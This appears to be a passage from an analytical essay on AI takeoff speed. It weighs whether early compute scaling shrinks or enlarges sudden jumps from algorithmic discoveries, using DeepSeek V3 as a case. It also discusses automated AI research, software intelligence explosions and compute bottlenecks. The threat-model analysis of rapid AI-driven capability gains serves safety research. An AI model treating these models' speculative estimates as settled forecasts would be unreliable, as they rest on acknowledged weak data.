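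Whether a slower takeoff is worth the years given up for it depends mostly on safety research, and we can't determine that from V3's training cost. How quickly other companies matched o1 is slightly relevant, because a developer with a few months' lead can't spend a year on safety without losing that lead.

DeepSeek matters most for the fifth premise, that no other stock can produce a comparable jump. Buying chips uses idle hardware and unspent money, but it doesn't by itself produce a better training method. After years of rapid scaling, V3 needed about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and most of that saving came from an idea published in 2017. At least one large company had therefore scaled up without using algorithmic improvements available to it. Whether such unused improvements could cause a sudden jump depends on how large they are, how quickly developers can adopt them, and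 how much compute developers have by then.

### Two worlds with the same undiscovered method

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in their physical compute. The late-scaling world has 1 unit and the early-scaling world has 10. In both, a method that nobody has found yet would make training ten times as efficient.

| | Late-scaling world | Early-scaling world |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1 | 10 |
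| Effective compute before the discovery | 1 | 10 |
| Effective compute afterwards, if the method works equally well at every scale | 10 | 100 |
| Effective compute afterwards, if most of the gain appears only at large scale | 2 | 100 |

If the method works equally well at every scale and developers adopt it at once, effective compute rises tenfold in both worlds. On the compute-centric measure of takeoff, a tenfold increase is a quarter of the distance to AGI. Early scaling doesn't make this jump smaller, but it does mean that the jump ends at 100 instead of 10.

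Which world is safer depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin. If they begin at 50 units of effective compute, only the early-scaling world jumps past that point. If they begin at 5, the late-scaling world jumps past it, while the early-scaling world had already reached it gradually through chip purchases, so its researchers have had time to study systems of that strength.

Suppose the late-scaling world also has another 9 units of compute in data centres that do other work. A company could then find the method and take over those chips in the same year, raising effective compute from 1 to 100. In that case, early scaling has reduced the largest possible jump from hundredfold to tenfold, which is a real benefit. But if nobody built those chips because AI companies never ordered them, the late-scaling world can only reach 10.

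Developers might instead find the tenfold gain bit by bit. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, it would take:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would take 25 months at 3x a year, 20 months at 4x, and 12 months at 10x. Companies would release several generations of models in that time, and people could see the improvement coming. If physical compute also grew 5x a year, it would contribute a factor of about 14 over the 20 months, more than the efficiency gain.

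In the last row of the table, the method instead doubles efficiency at every scale, and the remaining factor of 5 appears only with 10 units of compute. The discovery takes the late-scaling world from 1 to 2 and the early-scaling world from 10 to 100, so early scaling makes the proportional jump five times as large.

However, this assumes that nobody finds the method until the chips are in place. If researchers find it earlier, a tenfold increase in hardware raises effective compute fiftyfold, from 2 to 100. That rise would be fast but visible if companies bought the chips over several years. If they held back and then bought all the chips at once, it would be a larger jump than any in the early-scaling world. A scale-dependent gain therefore increases the danger both of scaling up before finding the method and of scaling up suddenly afterward.

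Real gains probably change more smoothly with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A method that followed this pattern and gave a tenfold gain in the early-scaling world would give about a fourfold gain in the late-scaling one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that some methods might even hurt performance at small scale, so that limits on compute would hinder their discovery as well as their use. Researchers in the late-scaling world might test such a method and reject it.

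### Two opposite lessons

Critics of early scaling can point out that it built the stock of chips that developers could use to exploit a sudden algorithmic discovery. If a discovery made training ten times more efficient, a run the size of V3's would produce a model that older methods would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B took. A run the size of Grok 4's would produce a model that older methods would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match, over a hundred times as much as Llama took.

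A future discovery could also save much more than V3 did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and estimates that switching to the transformer gave a roughly 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017. A gain of that size would cover nearly half the distance to AGI. Companies took years to scale up the transformer, which arrived when language models were weak and training runs were small, but the chips to scale up a comparable discovery in 2026 would already be installed.

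Defenders of the argument can reply that early scaling revealed efficiency gains while AI systems were still fairly weak. On METR's tests, V3 and R1 had time horizons of less than half an hour. Moonshot, Meta and Alibaba all released large mixture-of-experts models within seven months of V3. Those gains can't surprise anybody later, when the systems that use them are more dangerous.

Early scaling also pays for researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and they assume that total research effort tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year by the estimate they use, so efficiency roughly doubled each time effort doubled. If the relationship is causal, a smaller industry would have used up its algorithmic slack more slowly. But it would also have found fewer new methods, so the argument is strongest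 against a pause in which researchers keep improving algorithms while companies stop building large models.

The defenders' account fits the capability record better, since the leading models improved steadily while companies adopted better methods. But early scaling didn't guarantee that the savings would become public. Anyone could copy V3's methods because DeepSeek chose to publish them, whereas the closed American laboratories may have had some of the same methods and kept them secret. The wide spread of these methods makes it less likely that one company will gain a large lead, but it also means that more companies would have to agree to any slowdown.

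Neither side can compare the real industry with one that kept spending at the 2020 level. In that world, followers might not have had GPT-4 as proof of what was possible, and sparse experts might have seemed hardly worth the effort. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient in a decade. An industry limited to small models could have failed to discover large gains that it had no way to use.

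DeepSeek is also only one company, and it was following others. Its saving was about tenfold at most relative to a deliberately conservative model, and between 1.8- and 4.5-fold relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Amodei's figures. A saving of this size can't produce a sudden takeoff alone, but it doesn't rule out a much larger saving that nobody has found.

### When AI systems do the research

Who finds the better method doesn't matter in the two worlds above, but it would matter a great deal if AI systems started doing AI research themselves. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider systems that can do all of this research on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems' progress keeps accelerating, the result is a "software intelligence explosion".

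Early scaling is more dangerous in this case because the chips also run the automated researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train a leading model is enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If automated researchers in the late-scaling world needed 20 months to find the tenfold gain, the early-scaling world could run ten times as many and might find it in two months. The speedup would be less than tenfold, since parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

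Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/*r* − 1)

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows. Even so, efficiency improves about 30-fold in the first year, more than V3's advantage over Llama. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

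Eth and Davidson estimate from past data that *r* is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, partly because researchers could previously look for easy improvements each time compute reached a new scale. V3's sparse experts may be one such improvement, since the idea was old but probably became more valuable as models grew. DeepSeek also added H800s to High-Flyer's older A100s, so V3 isn't an example of progress with frozen compute, although Josephson offered it as one.

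Training time could also slow the process, because each new generation of AI researchers has to be trained. V3's final run took almost two months. R1-Zero's took about eight days and R1's about three, so a large improvement doesn't always require a long run. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain cuts the next run to a third of its length and leaves a factor of 10 for a better model.

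### Whether a lack of compute would stop the acceleration

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard economic formula. If *K* is the compute available for research and *L* is the amount of human or AI thinking, the speed of progress is:

(½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

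The number ρ measures how well thinking can replace compute. If it is negative, progress has a maximum speed no matter how many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times its present speed. Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

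A Forethought paper questions whether such estimates apply to AI research. They come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The paper estimates that ρ is probably between −0.2, which would limit the speedup to 32-fold, and 0, which would set no limit. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. On the compute-centric measure of takeoff, that growth is 1.25 times the whole distance to AGI.

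DeepSeek's experience gives this reply some support. The published experiments behind its own five methods took only a sixth as much compute as V3's training run, so a company can test many ideas on a modest stock of chips. But DeepSeek could choose from ideas that others had already tested at greater expense. A sceptic could also argue that the experiments that matter most are nearly as large as the leading models, and won't shrink if those models keep growing. Forethought responds that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run kept falling.

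Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how much more compute per employee a company uses when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If this elasticity is above 1, thinking and compute can replace each other fairly easily, while if it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually stops the acceleration. They estimated it at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models.

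The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are only 27 observations, two of them from DeepSeek, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

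Compute can matter a lot even if it sets no maximum speed. If ρ is 0 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, ten times as much thinking multiplies that effort by only 2.2. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), allowing for compute in this way cuts the returns to research to about a third of their previous level, which is too low for acceleration.

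### Why the rate of efficiency progress matters so much

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the need for experiments and examines whether AI could replace human thinking quickly enough for a lasting acceleration. It finds that AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, and that the compute needed to run it has to fall fast enough for a fixed stock of chips to supply enough automated researchers. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, but the inputs are too uncertain to treat that figure as an estimate of the probability. Efficiency, the second condition, was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

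V3 is relevant to this condition because it takes relatively little compute to run as well as to train. It uses about a tenth as many active parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, so the same chips can generate roughly ten times as many tokens. R1 loses much of that advantage because it generates long chains of reasoning.

In the paper's baseline, efficiency has to improve by at least 2.4x a year, the rate at which laboratory staff has been growing. The paper's central estimate is 2.5x, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

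Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a lasting acceleration has already begun only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive while those models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the effect seems to be growing, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

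The 15% threshold is based on the assumptions that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to the index. If the increase adds only 8 points, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, the threshold rises to 29%. If efficiency instead improves 10x a year and the other inputs keep their original values, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. The comparison between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too imprecise to distinguish between 3x and 10x a year.
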